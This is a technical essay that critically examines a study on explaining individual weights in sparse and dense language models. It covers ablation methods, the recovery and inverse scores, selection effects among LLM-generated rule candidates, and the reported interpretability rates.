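Small effects on the predictions grow roughly with this square. Zero ablation therefore overstates the information in a weight by an amount that depends only on the channel's mean, and the two ablations agree when that mean is zero. The optimal constant is usually close to the mean too. For a small weight on a single logit, this constant is *w* times an average of *s* that counts each position in proportion to $p_j(1-p_j)$, the prediction's sensitivity to that logit.

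Real models contain some extreme biases of this kind. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a few entries in the residual stream of LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, are about 10,000 times larger than the typical entry and nearly the same on every text. Setting those entries to zero at the layer where they first appear raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity. Setting them to their mean values instead left perplexity at 5.47.

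Such entries are indispensable to the model, but they carry almost no information about the input to later layers. Whether they "matter" depends on whether the word means being necessary or carrying information. The same ambiguity applies to a weight that reads from a nearly constant channel.

Zero and mean ablation agree more closely in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two methods on units involved in grammar. In five model families whose average activations are very close to zero, including Llama and Mistral, the resulting drops in accuracy correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

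Park and colleagues chose zero ablation despite the objections because their mathematical problems varied too much in length and content to give a meaningful average. In a pilot with mean ablation, disabling either of two groups of heads lowered the score from about 60 to about 50, so the method didn't distinguish the groups. Mean ablation is less of a problem for a single MLP weight, because the mean of one channel over a corpus is one number and easy to compute. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim nevertheless use zero ablation throughout. A weight that seems to have no short rule may therefore be acting partly as a bias, with a short rule for the part of its effect that varies. Their results don't show how many weights are like this.

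A different check replaces the weight itself with a typical weight. In experiments on Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small Google model, *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compares setting most or all of a matrix to zero with setting the same entries to the matrix's average. The median difference in KL was about 2%, because the average entry is close to zero. This shows that zero is not an unusual value for a weight, but it doesn't address the bias problem, which comes from the average input to the weight rather than from the average weight.

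### The noise floor and rare contexts

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim treat 10⁻⁶ nats as the noise floor, below which they cannot distinguish a weight's effect from measurement error. Some of this error comes from rounding. Near 2.34, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so a difference between two losses that is only a few times that size may be mostly rounding error. Dividing by such a difference also gives unreliable results, which matters when the loss is used to test a rule.

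A weight can fall below the floor because it has almost no effect anywhere, or because it has an effect only in a rare context. A change of one nat at one position in a million gives the same average impact, 10⁻⁶, as a change of a millionth of a nat at every position.

The sample may also miss the contexts where a weight matters. A random sample of 100,000 positions has a 90% chance of missing a context that occurs once in a million positions. If a weight has no effect at any of *n* randomly chosen positions, we can be 95% confident only that it acts at fewer than about 3 in every *n* positions. Text from a corpus supports an even weaker conclusion, because neighbouring positions come from the same document and are often alike.

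In the sparse model of simple stories, the neuron most active on words like "announced" has 86 nonzero input weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim ranked these by the largest KL divergence that removing each one caused at any position in a sample of 5,000 sequences. They analysed the top 20 and left out the other 66, whose effects were below the noise floor on that sample. Ranking by the largest value keeps a single strong effect from being diluted by thousands of positions where nothing happens, but it misses effects in contexts that the sample lacks. Some of the 66 may be useless leftovers of training, and others may matter for words that seldom appear in children's stories. More text would be needed to tell which are which.

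### How much text it takes to find the sign

Measuring KL requires only a few positions where the weight acts, provided one can find them. Determining the sign of the mean change in loss requires far more, even for a weight with a simple function. In the calibrated case of the example with "the", that word comes next 10% of the time. Removing the weight improves the prediction at the other 90% of positions, but the weight is still useful on average because it helps enough when "the" does come next.

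This means that estimating the average reliably takes many positions. Where the weight acts, the change in loss has a mean of 0.035 nats and a standard deviation of 0.3. If the positions are independent, a 95% confidence interval around the mean excludes zero only after about 290 of them. The number grows quickly for weaker weights, because the mean shrinks with the square of *sw* while the standard deviation shrinks only in proportion to it. For a weight that adds 0.01 to the logit instead of 1, it is about 1.7 million positions, or 1.7 billion tokens of text if the weight acts at one position in a thousand.

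Turner and colleagues used 1 billion tokens for each estimate of helpfulness, roughly ten times as much text as they had trained the model on. They also measured the change in loss separately on batches of 16,384 tokens. For most weights, including some whose overall mean was clearly positive, these changes were spread widely on both sides of zero. A researcher with only one or two batches could easily have called a helpful weight harmful.

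With enough text, even a negligible effect becomes statistically significant. Turner and colleagues therefore also compare each confidence interval with a band around zero that they treat as no effect. A weight counts as helpful only if its whole interval lies above the band, and as having practically no effect only if its whole interval lies inside it. If the interval crosses an edge of the band, the weight remains uncertain.

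They choose the width of the band by calculating what an average weight could contribute. Guessing uniformly among the model's 4,096 tokens would give a loss of 8.32 nats, and the trained model's loss is 3.38. Together, the virtual weights therefore reduce the loss by 4.94 nats per token, and an equal share for each of the 331 million is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ nats. That is far below Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's noise floor, but their sparse models have only tens of thousands of nonzero weights, so an equal share there would be much larger.

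## Testing a description of when a weight matters

A sparse transformer has too many nonzero weights to describe by hand, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim have a large language model write the descriptions (Google's Gemini 3 Flash in most of their experiments) and test each one automatically on the transformer itself. They follow this procedure for each weight.

1. Run the transformer twice on the same slice of text, once unchanged and once with the weight set to zero.
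2. Calculate the KL divergence between the two predictions at every position, and rank the positions by it.
3. Starting from the top, keep positions until together they hold 90% of the total KL.
4. Show the language model these positions, each with 8 tokens of text on either side. Ask for a short Python function that is true at such positions, and for a one-line description.
5. Collect 100 candidate functions in this way.
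6. Score each candidate by switching the weight on only where the function is true, and keep the candidate with the highest score.

Step 3 selects fewer positions when the effect is more concentrated. If zeroing a weight gave KL values of 0.50, 0.30, 0.12 and 0.08 nats at four positions and zero everywhere else, step 3 would select only the first three, which make up 92% of the total. If zeroing the weight changed every prediction equally, step 3 would select 90% of the positions in the text.

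The rules in the earlier sections are Python functions, which Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim call predicates. A rule can inspect the current token and its neighbours. The prompt specifies rules that cover the affected positions rather than elegant ones. Nobody edits the code, which sometimes contains small mistakes.

The window of 8 tokens matters for weights like the one that makes a closing quotation mark less likely inside an open string. You can't tell from the current token alone whether a quotation mark opens or closes a string. For this weight, the best rule limited to the current token scored −0.98, and the best rule that could look back up to 8 tokens scored 0.83.

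### Recovery, inverse and coverage

The scoring step needs two more versions of the transformer for each rule *f*. One has the weight zeroed everywhere except where *f* is true, and its average loss is $\text{CE}_f$. The other has the weight zeroed everywhere except where *f* is false, with average loss $\text{CE}_{\neg f}$. As before, $\text{CE}_0$ is the loss of the unchanged model, and ΔCE is the rise in loss when the weight is zero everywhere. Then

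$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_f - \text{CE}_0}{\Delta\text{CE}}, \qquad \text{inverse}(f) = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\neg f} - \text{CE}_0}{\Delta\text{CE}}.$$

Suppose the loss is 2.3400 nats with the weight and 2.3404 without it. If restoring the weight only where the rule is true brings the loss down to 2.3401, the rule has undone three quarters of the damage, and its recovery is 0.75. A good rule should have a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. The score combines the two by taking the worse result:

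$$\text{score}(f) = \min\big(\text{recovery}(f),\; 1 - \text{inverse}(f)\big).$$

A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and has coverage above zero but no more than 0.5. Coverage is the fraction of positions at which the rule is true.

### Two checks that are nearly one

Recovery and inverse are almost the same measurement, although Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim present them as complementary checks, with the inverse meant to catch rules that are too broad.

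Suppose that zeroing the weight at one position adds a fixed amount to the total loss, whether or not the weight is zero at other positions. Let *A* be the sum of these amounts over the positions where the rule is true, and *B* the sum over the positions where it is false. Zeroing the weight everywhere costs *A* + *B*. Restoring it only where the rule is true leaves a cost of *B*, and restoring it only where the rule is false leaves a cost of *A*. Therefore

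$$\text{recovery} = \frac{A}{A+B}, \qquad \text{inverse} = \frac{B}{A+B},$$

and the two add up to 1. The score is then the same as the recovery, and calculating the inverse adds no information.

This is exact for a weight in the last MLP. No attention comes after that block, so the weight's value at one position can affect only the prediction at that position. In earlier layers, attention can carry the effect to later positions, where effects from several positions may combine. For example, if two earlier tokens carry the same information, restoring the weight at either one might be enough to repair a later prediction. A rule that is true at only one of the two could then have both a high recovery and a high inverse.

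Such interactions appear to be small in the published examples. (Pythia-70m, in the last row, is an ordinary model with about 70 million parameters.)

| Weight | Recovery | Inverse | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse story model, matters at "as" | 1.22 | −0.22 | 1.00 |
| Sparse story model, matters at "would" and "could" | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Sparse Python model, feeds a single-quote neuron | 0.94 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
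| Sparse Python model, feeds the same neuron | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Dense story model | 0.96 | 0.10 | 1.06 |
| Pythia-70m | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.98 |

The sums stay within 0.06 of 1. These are a few illustrated weights rather than a random sample, but they come from all four models.

Barez and colleagues distinguish whether a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour (it works alone) from whether it is necessary (the behaviour gets worse without it), and write that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once. The parts of a circuit work together on a single prediction, and one part can replace another. Separate positions in a text seldom do this, so for them the two questions have nearly the same answer.

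The inverse can't detect a rule that is too broad. As a rule grows to include more of the weight's effect, its recovery rises and its inverse falls, which both improve the score. A rule that is true everywhere gets a perfect score, with a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim recognise this case and exclude it with the coverage cap, which is the only part of the test that limits breadth.

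### Four cases

The following cases assume a text of 1,000 positions and additive effects. The third column gives the total change in loss, in nats, from zeroing the weight where the rule is true, and the fourth gives the total from zeroing it where the rule is false.

| Case | Coverage | Where true (*A*) | Where false (*B*) | Recovery | Inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp rule | 1% | +0.98 | +0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
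| Broad rule | 50% | +0.75 | +0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Weight that hurts elsewhere | 1% | +1.22 | −0.22 | 1.22 | −0.22 |
| Gains and losses that nearly cancel | 1% | +1.00 | −0.99 | 100 | −99 |

All four rules pass. The test is meant to find the sharp rule, which picks out ten positions that account for almost all of the weight's effect.

To judge the broad rule, we need to know what a meaningless rule would score. A rule that is true at a random fraction *p* of positions, unrelated to the weight, includes on average a fraction *p* of the effect. Its recovery is therefore about *p*, its inverse's recovery is about 1 − *p*, and its score is about *p*. At the coverage cap, a random rule scores about 0.5 on average, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that this is well below the threshold.

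The broad rule does only slightly better than that. The average effect is 0.0015 nats where the rule is true and 0.0005 where it is false, a ratio of three to one. If a rule with 1% coverage had the same score of 0.75, the ratio would be about 300 to one. A reader would learn far more from the narrow rule, because it picks out ten positions instead of five hundred. Rescaling the score to (recovery − *p*)/(1 − *p*), which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect rule, would correct for this. The broad rule would then score 0.50 and the narrow one 0.75.

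Neuron descriptions have the same problem. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine a neuron that is active on pictures of pets. Recall, the share of the neuron's active cases that a description includes, is perfect for both "pet" and "animal". Precision, the share of described cases in which the neuron is active, is perfect for both "pet" and "dog". They argue that a reliable measure should score the right description higher than either a broader or a narrower one. Only 5 of the 18 measures they tested did so consistently. One of the five divides the number of cases that are both described and active by the number that are described, active or both.

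Recovery is a kind of recall in which each position counts in proportion to its effect on the loss. If a weight matters only at "import" and "from", a rule that also includes every comma, bracket and line break has the same recovery as the exact rule, provided the weight does nothing at the added positions. Below the cap, the score does not penalize such additions. The language model probably leaves out many unrelated tokens anyway, because it is shown only affected positions.

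### Recovery above 1

In the third case, the weight improves predictions where the rule is true and, on balance, worsens them elsewhere. Restoring it only where the rule is true keeps the benefit without the harm, so the model predicts better than the original. The numbers match those of the published weight that matters at "as".

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim regard a negative inverse as direct evidence that a rule describes "a real, localized effect". This is partly right. A negative inverse means that keeping the weight only where the rule is false is worse than removing it everywhere. Unless that difference is measurement noise, the weight must do something different where the rule is true than where it is false. But a negative inverse also means that the weight has an effect outside the rule that the rule doesn't describe.

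A rule can score higher by leaving out places where the weight hurts predictions. Suppose the weight helps by a total of 1.22 nats at "as" and hurts by 0.22 at commas. A rule that covers only "as" scores 1.22, while a rule that covers both, and so every place the weight matters, scores 1.00. The procedure therefore keeps the less complete rule. Penalizing scores above 1 as much as scores below 1 would fix this, but the pass criterion has no upper limit.

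In the fourth case, the score is meaningless because the gains and losses almost cancel. The weight's total effect is 0.01 nats, so the formulas divide by a number much smaller than the effects they compare. If the harm were 1.01 nats instead of 0.99, a difference spread over a thousand positions, the total would be −0.01, and the recovery would fall from 100, the best score in the study, to −100, the worst.

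Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim attribute recoveries above 1 to weights with a very small ΔCE and mark them in their figures as numerically unreliable, but they still list the "as" weight among their strongest examples. The marks depend on the size of ΔCE, which is an imperfect guide because a weight's ΔCE can be well above the noise floor and still be the small difference between two much larger effects. Reporting the total gain and the total loss separately would help.

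Near-cancellation might also explain part of the string-closing weight's best score of −0.98. A rule that selected one rare, irrelevant token would have scored about zero. Every candidate must instead have selected positions where the weight's net effect was opposite to its overall effect and nearly as large. That can easily happen if the weight helps predictions inside strings and hurts them where strings end.

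### Positions chosen by KL, rules scored by loss

The language model is given the positions with the largest KL, but the score depends on the loss. Zeroing the weight changes the prediction at a comma in the example above, so the language model may be given contexts with commas. Including commas in a candidate rule then lowers its score, even though the rule describes the evidence correctly.

A rule can also miss places where the weight changes predictions without making them better or worse on average. If this happens at commas, a rule does no better by including them, however large the KL is there. The kept rule therefore describes where the weight has a net effect on the loss, which is narrower than where it changes predictions.

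One could use KL for both steps by replacing the loss in the recovery formula with the average KL from the original model's predictions. For a weight in the last MLP, this version of recovery would be the share of the total KL at the positions where the rule is true. It would always lie between 0 and 1, and gains and losses couldn't cancel. A rule that named both "as" and commas would score higher than one that named only "as". But the score would count useless effects on predictions as much as useful ones, and it would still need a limit on coverage.

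### The best of 100

Choosing the highest of 100 scores favours rules that score well by chance on the text at hand. In the calibrated example with "the", removing the weight raises the loss by 0.035 nats on average where the weight acts, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Suppose the weight acts at 290 positions in a slice of text, and a rule is true at a random half of all positions.

Such a rule scores 0.5 on average. The standard deviation is about 0.25 because a few positions where "the" came next account for most of the total. Out of 100 independent rules of this kind, about 16 would reach the passing score of 0.75, and the best would score about 1.1. The coverage cap limits only the average random score to 0.5, although Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim write that it bounds the random score itself. If the weight acted at 29,000 positions instead, the standard deviation would be 0.025 and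 no random rule would come close to passing.

Real candidates are not random, and many of the 100 resemble each other, so there are fewer independent chances of a lucky pass than this. Luck still raises the pass rate, though. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim varied the number of candidates from 1 to 150, pass rates rose and then levelled off at around 100 for the sparse models. With more candidates, the language model is more likely to find a good rule, but also more likely to find one that passes by luck.

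The remedy is to test the chosen rule on fresh text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim cut the corpus into 12 slices that don't overlap.

| Slices | Use |
|---|---|
| 1 | Write the 100 candidates and choose the best |
| 1 | Score the chosen rule once on text that played no part in writing or choosing it |
| 10 | Score the chosen rule ten times, for the average and its standard error |

A lucky rule has no advantage on the new slices. The random rule from the example would again have a 16% chance of passing on any one of them, but only about one chance in a thousand of averaging 0.75 over ten. (This treats ΔCE as equal in every slice. In practice it varies, and a slice where it happens to fall near zero can produce an extreme score. This usually makes a weight fail, because one extreme score greatly increases the standard error.)

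The study's main result, the robust rate, is based on the ten slices. A weight counts towards it if its average score is at least 0.75 and is more than two standard errors from a baseline for uninterpretable weights. Meeting both conditions shows that a weight's rule works better than chance on fresh text, but not that its true average is at least 0.75. For example, if the baseline is no higher than 0.5, the score of a random rule, a weight with a measured average of 0.76 and a standard error of 0.05 would count, although its true average could easily be below 0.75.

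Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, addresses the general selection problem, in which the usual confidence intervals are too optimistic when researchers test many candidates and report the best. One correction is to divide the permitted error probability by the number of candidates. Testing the winner on fresh text is simpler and doesn't require scores with fixed limits. Asiaee's intervals do require fixed limits, so he restricts each measured recovery to the range from 0 to 1 before averaging. For weights, this would hide values above 1, which are a sign of harm elsewhere. He also notes that a precise estimate doesn't make the measure itself a good one. Testing on held-out slices doesn't either, because a broad rule with 75% of the effect would do as well on fresh text as on the original, and so would a rule that leaves out a consistent harmful effect.

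### Causal scrubbing

Conditionally ablating a weight is one of a family of tests that remove everything an explanation treats as irrelevant and measure how well the model still works. Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published the most general of these tests in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022).

A hypothesis in causal scrubbing states which parts of a model matter for a behaviour and what each part represents. If a part represents only whether the text starts with an open bracket, then for a text that does, swapping in the part's value from another such text should not hurt performance. The algorithm picks that other text at random, makes the swap, and does the same for all the parts that feed into the first one. Parts that are unimportant under the hypothesis get values from any text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform about as well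 with all these replacements made at once.

Redwood Research tested three claims about a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. On a scale where 100% is the original loss and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels, two of the claims together recovered 88%, another pair recovered 84%, and all three recovered 72%. Combining all three made the hypothesis more specific, which permitted more replacements and lowered the score. In both tests, a vague explanation passes more easily. The hypothesis that everything matters, like the always-true rule, can't fail, because it permits no replacements.

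Causal scrubbing and the weight test differ mainly in what their replacements remove. Causal scrubbing tests what information a part carries, while the weight test checks only where the weight is needed and leaves its contribution unchanged there. Redwood Research also uses resample ablation rather than zero ablation.

Both tests can overrate an explanation that ignores harmful effects. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that uses a rule of thumb and has other parts that suppress it where it doesn't apply. Where the rule of thumb does apply, those parts only do harm, so a hypothesis that ignores them gets a better result than it should. The proposed remedy is to let an adversary add whatever detail to the hypothesis changes the result most. For a weight, the adversary would look for a group of positions outside the rule where restoring the weight changes the loss, such as the commas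 in the example with "as".

It is also hard to say how much recovery is enough. A researcher who helped develop causal scrubbing later wrote that he had been "pretty wrong" to think he knew what the percentage of explained loss meant. He suggested validating explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's threshold of 0.75 has no deeper justification, although they report that the four models keep the same order at every threshold they tried.

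### Tests of neuron descriptions

Most scores for neuron descriptions measure whether a description predicts when the neuron is active. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) points out that this approach is entirely correlational. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested descriptions against both the activity and the effect of neurons. GPT-4 had written the descriptions for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters.

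The first test used 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 under the original method. The neurons were active on only 64% of the examples that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions fitted only 50% of the examples on which the neurons were active. The original scores were high partly because they were based on only ten text samples per neuron, five with the strongest activity and five random ones. If a neuron responds only to "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001", a random sample will almost never contain "2001", so the error goes unnoticed. The weight test is less likely to miss an effect because it runs on every position of a slice, but it is no less vulnerable to descriptions that are too broad.

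The second test swapped activations between prompts. If a neuron represents the year in "The year after 2023 is", giving it the value it has for the year 2000 should make the model answer 2001. Huang and colleagues tried this with groups of neurons chosen by their descriptions. On most tasks, these groups had no more effect than random groups of the same size. They found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough.

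Those random groups are a useful control. The equivalent for weights would be to score each weight with a rule written for another weight in the same model. Common tokens such as punctuation may account for a good part of many weights' effects, so a rule that names them could score well for weights it was not written for. Swapping rules this way would measure their specificity more realistically than a calculation with random positions.

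Huang and colleagues also suggested replacing English with a programming language, because phrases such as "related to" leave it unclear what a description includes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's rules avoid this ambiguity because they are Python functions that return either true or false at each position. Each rule also has a one-line English description, which the test doesn't evaluate. For example, one rule in the dense story model is labeled "conjunction suppression at boundary", but its code only checks whether the current token is in a list that includes the comma. A high score supports the list as a description of when the weight matters, but doesn't show that the weight suppresses conjunctions.

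More recent tests address claims of that kind directly. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), a language model is given a neuron's description and three sets of generated text, and must pick the set produced by amplifying that neuron. *SAEExplainer* (2026) combines such a test with one for the inputs that activate a feature. In a similar test for weights, a judge could see how zeroing each of several weights changes next-token probabilities, then pick the changes that match the description "conjunction suppression".

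## How many weights can be explained in sparse and dense models

In the sparse Python model, about 15% of the nonzero weights have a rule that reliably passes the test on fresh text, compared with only 0.4% of the weights in Pythia-70m. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude from results like these that single weights are far easier to explain in sparse transformers than in dense ones, meaning ordinary models with few or no zero weights. But the sparse models also differ from the dense ones in other ways, mostly because of how they were trained.

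### Training a model to use few weights

Gao and colleagues train the model as usual, except that after each weight update they keep only the entries with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. For example, if they kept two entries of a matrix containing 0.9, −0.7, 0.4, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.05, they would keep 0.9 and −0.7. They keep the same fraction of entries in every matrix, and they apply the limit to embeddings and constant offsets too.

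A weight set to zero can become nonzero again. The optimiser still calculates how changing it would affect the loss, and if the next update makes it larger than the smallest nonzero weight, it replaces that weight. Training therefore also searches for the best set of connections. It starts with all of them and steadily lowers the limit on nonzero weights over the first half of the run, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end.

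The limit should discourage superposition. A neuron that can read only a few channels can't combine small parts of a concept spread over hundreds of them, so training favours giving the concept its own channel. In a short post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao says the main advantage of the method is certainty that most features don't interact, because most connections are exactly zero.

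In these models, only about one activation in four can be nonzero, including the channel values that each MLP reads. The models also have a separate dense table that adjusts the logits based on the current token alone, so the sparse weights don't have to store which pairs of tokens are common.

### Smaller circuits, at a high price

Gao and colleagues tested the method by comparing circuits. For each of their 20 Python tasks, they looked for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task with every other node frozen at its average value. They then counted the edges between those nodes. On average, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Removing only the circuit's nodes from the full model badly damaged its performance on the task.

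Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the comparison on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two pronoun tasks. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Drori also argues that the search used to find these circuits can return ones that the full model doesn't use. The test for single weights doesn't involve such a search, so it doesn't have that problem.

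The parts of a small circuit can have more than one function. Gao and colleagues checked the nodes of the quotation-mark circuit on their whole pretraining distribution, and only some had the same meaning everywhere. In circuits for harder tasks, a concept was often spread over several nodes that also did other things. One circuit counts how deeply lists are nested, and its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues think that circuit would be difficult to trace without examples of the task. We should therefore expect some weights in a sparse model to be hard to describe briefly.

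Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, but the zeros in sparse models are scattered at random and break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for block multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. The zeros save little computation during training anyway, because training starts with a dense model and calculates gradients for all the weights throughout.

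Making a model sparser while keeping its total number of weights fixed also raises its loss. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both its loss and its circuits, but only up to a point. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still list both this problem and the cost of training as unsolved. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the ability of the best dense ones.

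### The four models

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested two sparse models and two dense ones. They randomly sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of each, so their rates don't cover attention or the embeddings.

| Model | Weights that are zero | Training text | Text used for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, sparse | about 99% | generated Python code | CodeParrot |
| Drori, sparse | about 98% | SimpleStories, a set of short stories | SimpleStories |
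| Drori, dense | almost none | SimpleStories | SimpleStories |
| Pythia-70m, dense | almost none | The Pile, a large mixed collection | The Pile |

The Gao model has the worst match between training and test text. Two versions of GPT-4 wrote its training data, which consists of 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple and repetitive Python and 25 billion tokens of Python closer to ordinary code. Human programmers wrote the code in CodeParrot, the test text. The model predicts CodeParrot better than English or French text, but it would probably do the same with any collection of Python.

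Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, ran into this problem while building an online viewer for the same model. Existing Python datasets had comments, names and strings containing words the model had never learned, and the examples that activated its neurons most strongly made no sense. Removing or replacing those words gave clearer examples. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim don't report cleaning CodeParrot this way. Unfamiliar words may have hidden some good rules, which would make the rate for the Gao model too low.

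The two Drori models make the best comparison because they learned from the same text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim write that they also have the same architecture, but Drori's own description gives them very different sizes. Both have two layers. The dense model has 128 residual channels and 1.4 million weights. The sparse model that fits the description in the preprint has 1,024 channels and half a million nonzero weights, one in 64 of its total. (The preprint also mentions a dense output layer, which Drori doesn't, so the match isn't certain.)

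If both models have four neurons per residual channel, which is the usual ratio, they have the same number of nonzero MLP weights. A two-layer model of width *d* then has $16d^2$ MLP weights, which is 262,144 for the dense model. The sparse model has 64 times as many, but only one in 64 is nonzero, so it also has 262,144 nonzero weights. These are spread over more neurons, with 4,096 per layer averaging 16 inputs each, compared with 512 per layer with 128 inputs each in the dense model.

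### The pass rates

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report each model's rate on the text that produced the rules, its rate on one fresh slice of text, and its robust rate over ten more slices. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors.

| Model | Same text | One fresh slice | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, sparse | 37.3 ± 3.9% | 35.3 ± 3.9% | 15.0 ± 1.7% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 ± 1.5% | 17.2 ± 1.4% | 9.6 ± 1.1% |
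| Drori, dense | 13.2 ± 1.4% | 9.0 ± 1.2% | 1.5 ± 0.6% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 ± 0.9% | 5.0 ± 0.6% | 0.4 ± 0.3% |

The gap between the sparse and dense models widens as the test gets stricter. Drori's sparse model has 1.6 times the dense model's rate in the first column, 1.9 times in the second and 6.4 times in the third. The third column's difference, 8.1 percentage points, is more than six times its standard error, so random sampling of weights can't explain it.

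Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights have no rule that passes. At the robust rate, this is true of 85% of them in the Gao model and 90% in Drori's sparse model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim write that "the great majority of parameters" in these models have explanations, but they also count the zeros, which need none. In a model with 99% zeros, the zeros contribute 99 percentage points to that majority and the rules contribute 0.15.

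According to the preprint, its captions give the sample sizes, but they don't. We can estimate them from the standard errors, because a proportion *p* measured on *n* independent weights has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Solving for *n* gives these estimates.

| Model | Same text | One fresh slice | Robust rate | Weights that pass robustly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, sparse | 154 | 150 | 441 | about 66 |
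| Drori, sparse | 748 | 727 | 717 | about 69 |
| Drori, dense | 585 | 569 | 410 | about 6 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 1,304 | 1,319 | 443 | about 2 |

These estimates are rough because the published errors have at most two digits. For Drori's sparse model, all three columns could come from one sample of weights. For the other models, the estimates differ by more than rounding can explain, so the robust rates seem to come from different samples than the other two columns. If so, the Gao model's fall from 35.3% to 15.0% reflects both a stricter test and a different sample of weights. Each dense model's robust rate depends on a handful of weights, which is enough to show that the rates are low but not which dense model has the lower one.

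Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also measure reliability, the share of the differences between weights' scores that would remain on new text. They take the variance of the scores across a model's weights, subtract the part that comes from changes between slices, and divide the result by the total variance. Reliability is 47% for Pythia and 85–90% for the sparse models.

They take this to mean that scores in sparse models reflect the weights, while scores in Pythia largely reflect the text. But low reliability can also mean that the measurement is too coarse. A bathroom scale can reliably measure differences in weight between people but not between postal letters, even though each letter has a definite weight.

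### Which percentage to quote

The reported ranges for the share of weights this study can explain differ considerably. The listing for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, is titled *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* and gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, measured on one new sample. The preprint's introduction gives up to 20–30% and 0–3%, but only for weights with a large effect on the loss.

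The preprint's abstract gives a range of 12–31% for sparse models, which doesn't follow from the table. The rates for the two sparse models are 21% and 37% on the same text, 17% and 35% on one fresh slice, and 10% and 15% by the robust measure. The preprint doesn't explain where 12 and 31 come from. They may be left over from an earlier set of runs.

The robust rates are the best ones to quote. They are 10–15% of nonzero MLP weights in the sparse models and 0.4–1.5% in the dense ones. Weights can still pass by luck on a single fresh slice, which matters most in the dense models. For example, 5% of Pythia's weights pass on one slice, but hardly any keep a high average over ten.

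### Weak weights are harder to test

The weights that pass mostly have large effects. Among weights in the sparse models whose removal changes the average loss by at least 10⁻⁴ nats, roughly a quarter pass robustly. (In another passage, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim write that "most" of these weights are interpretable, which contradicts their own figure.) The dense models have few weights with effects this large, and the Pythia sample has none.

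Dense weights may fail because they are weak. If a weight feeds one logit, making its contribution ten times smaller makes its effect on the loss about a hundred times smaller and its score ten times as noisy.

Suppose two weights act at the same positions and have equally accurate rules, each with a true score of 0.85, and the baseline is 0.5. The stronger weight changes the loss by 10⁻⁴ nats, and its average score has a standard error of 0.02. Its score is 17.5 standard errors above the baseline, far more than the two required to pass. The weaker weight changes the loss by 10⁻⁶ nats, and its standard error is 0.2. Its score is only 1.75 standard errors above the baseline, so it typically fails even though its rule is just as accurate. Measuring its score as precisely as the stronger weight's would take 100 times as much text.

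The weak weight's scores are also noisy, which makes it easy to pick a bad rule over a good one from the 100 candidates. The bad rule then fails on fresh text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim attribute most of the widening gap on fresh text to dense weights whose scores fall back towards the level of a random rule. That would happen if the weights had no good rule, or if noise kept a good rule from being picked.

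In response to the concern about weak weights, the paper reports that the order of the models holds "within every impact bin", meaning among weights with effects of similar size. This is the right kind of comparison and the best evidence that weakness isn't the whole explanation, but it has gaps. Among the strongest weights, the sample has none from Pythia and little data on the other dense model. Scores at the noise floor are meaningless for every model. That leaves the weights in between, few of which pass in any model.

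Even two weights with the same net effect may not be equally easy to test, because a weight whose gains and losses nearly cancel has a much noisier score. If dense models have more such weights, they will have lower pass rates within each bin too. Whether this is a measurement problem is partly a matter of judgment, because such weights are also less likely to have a clear function.

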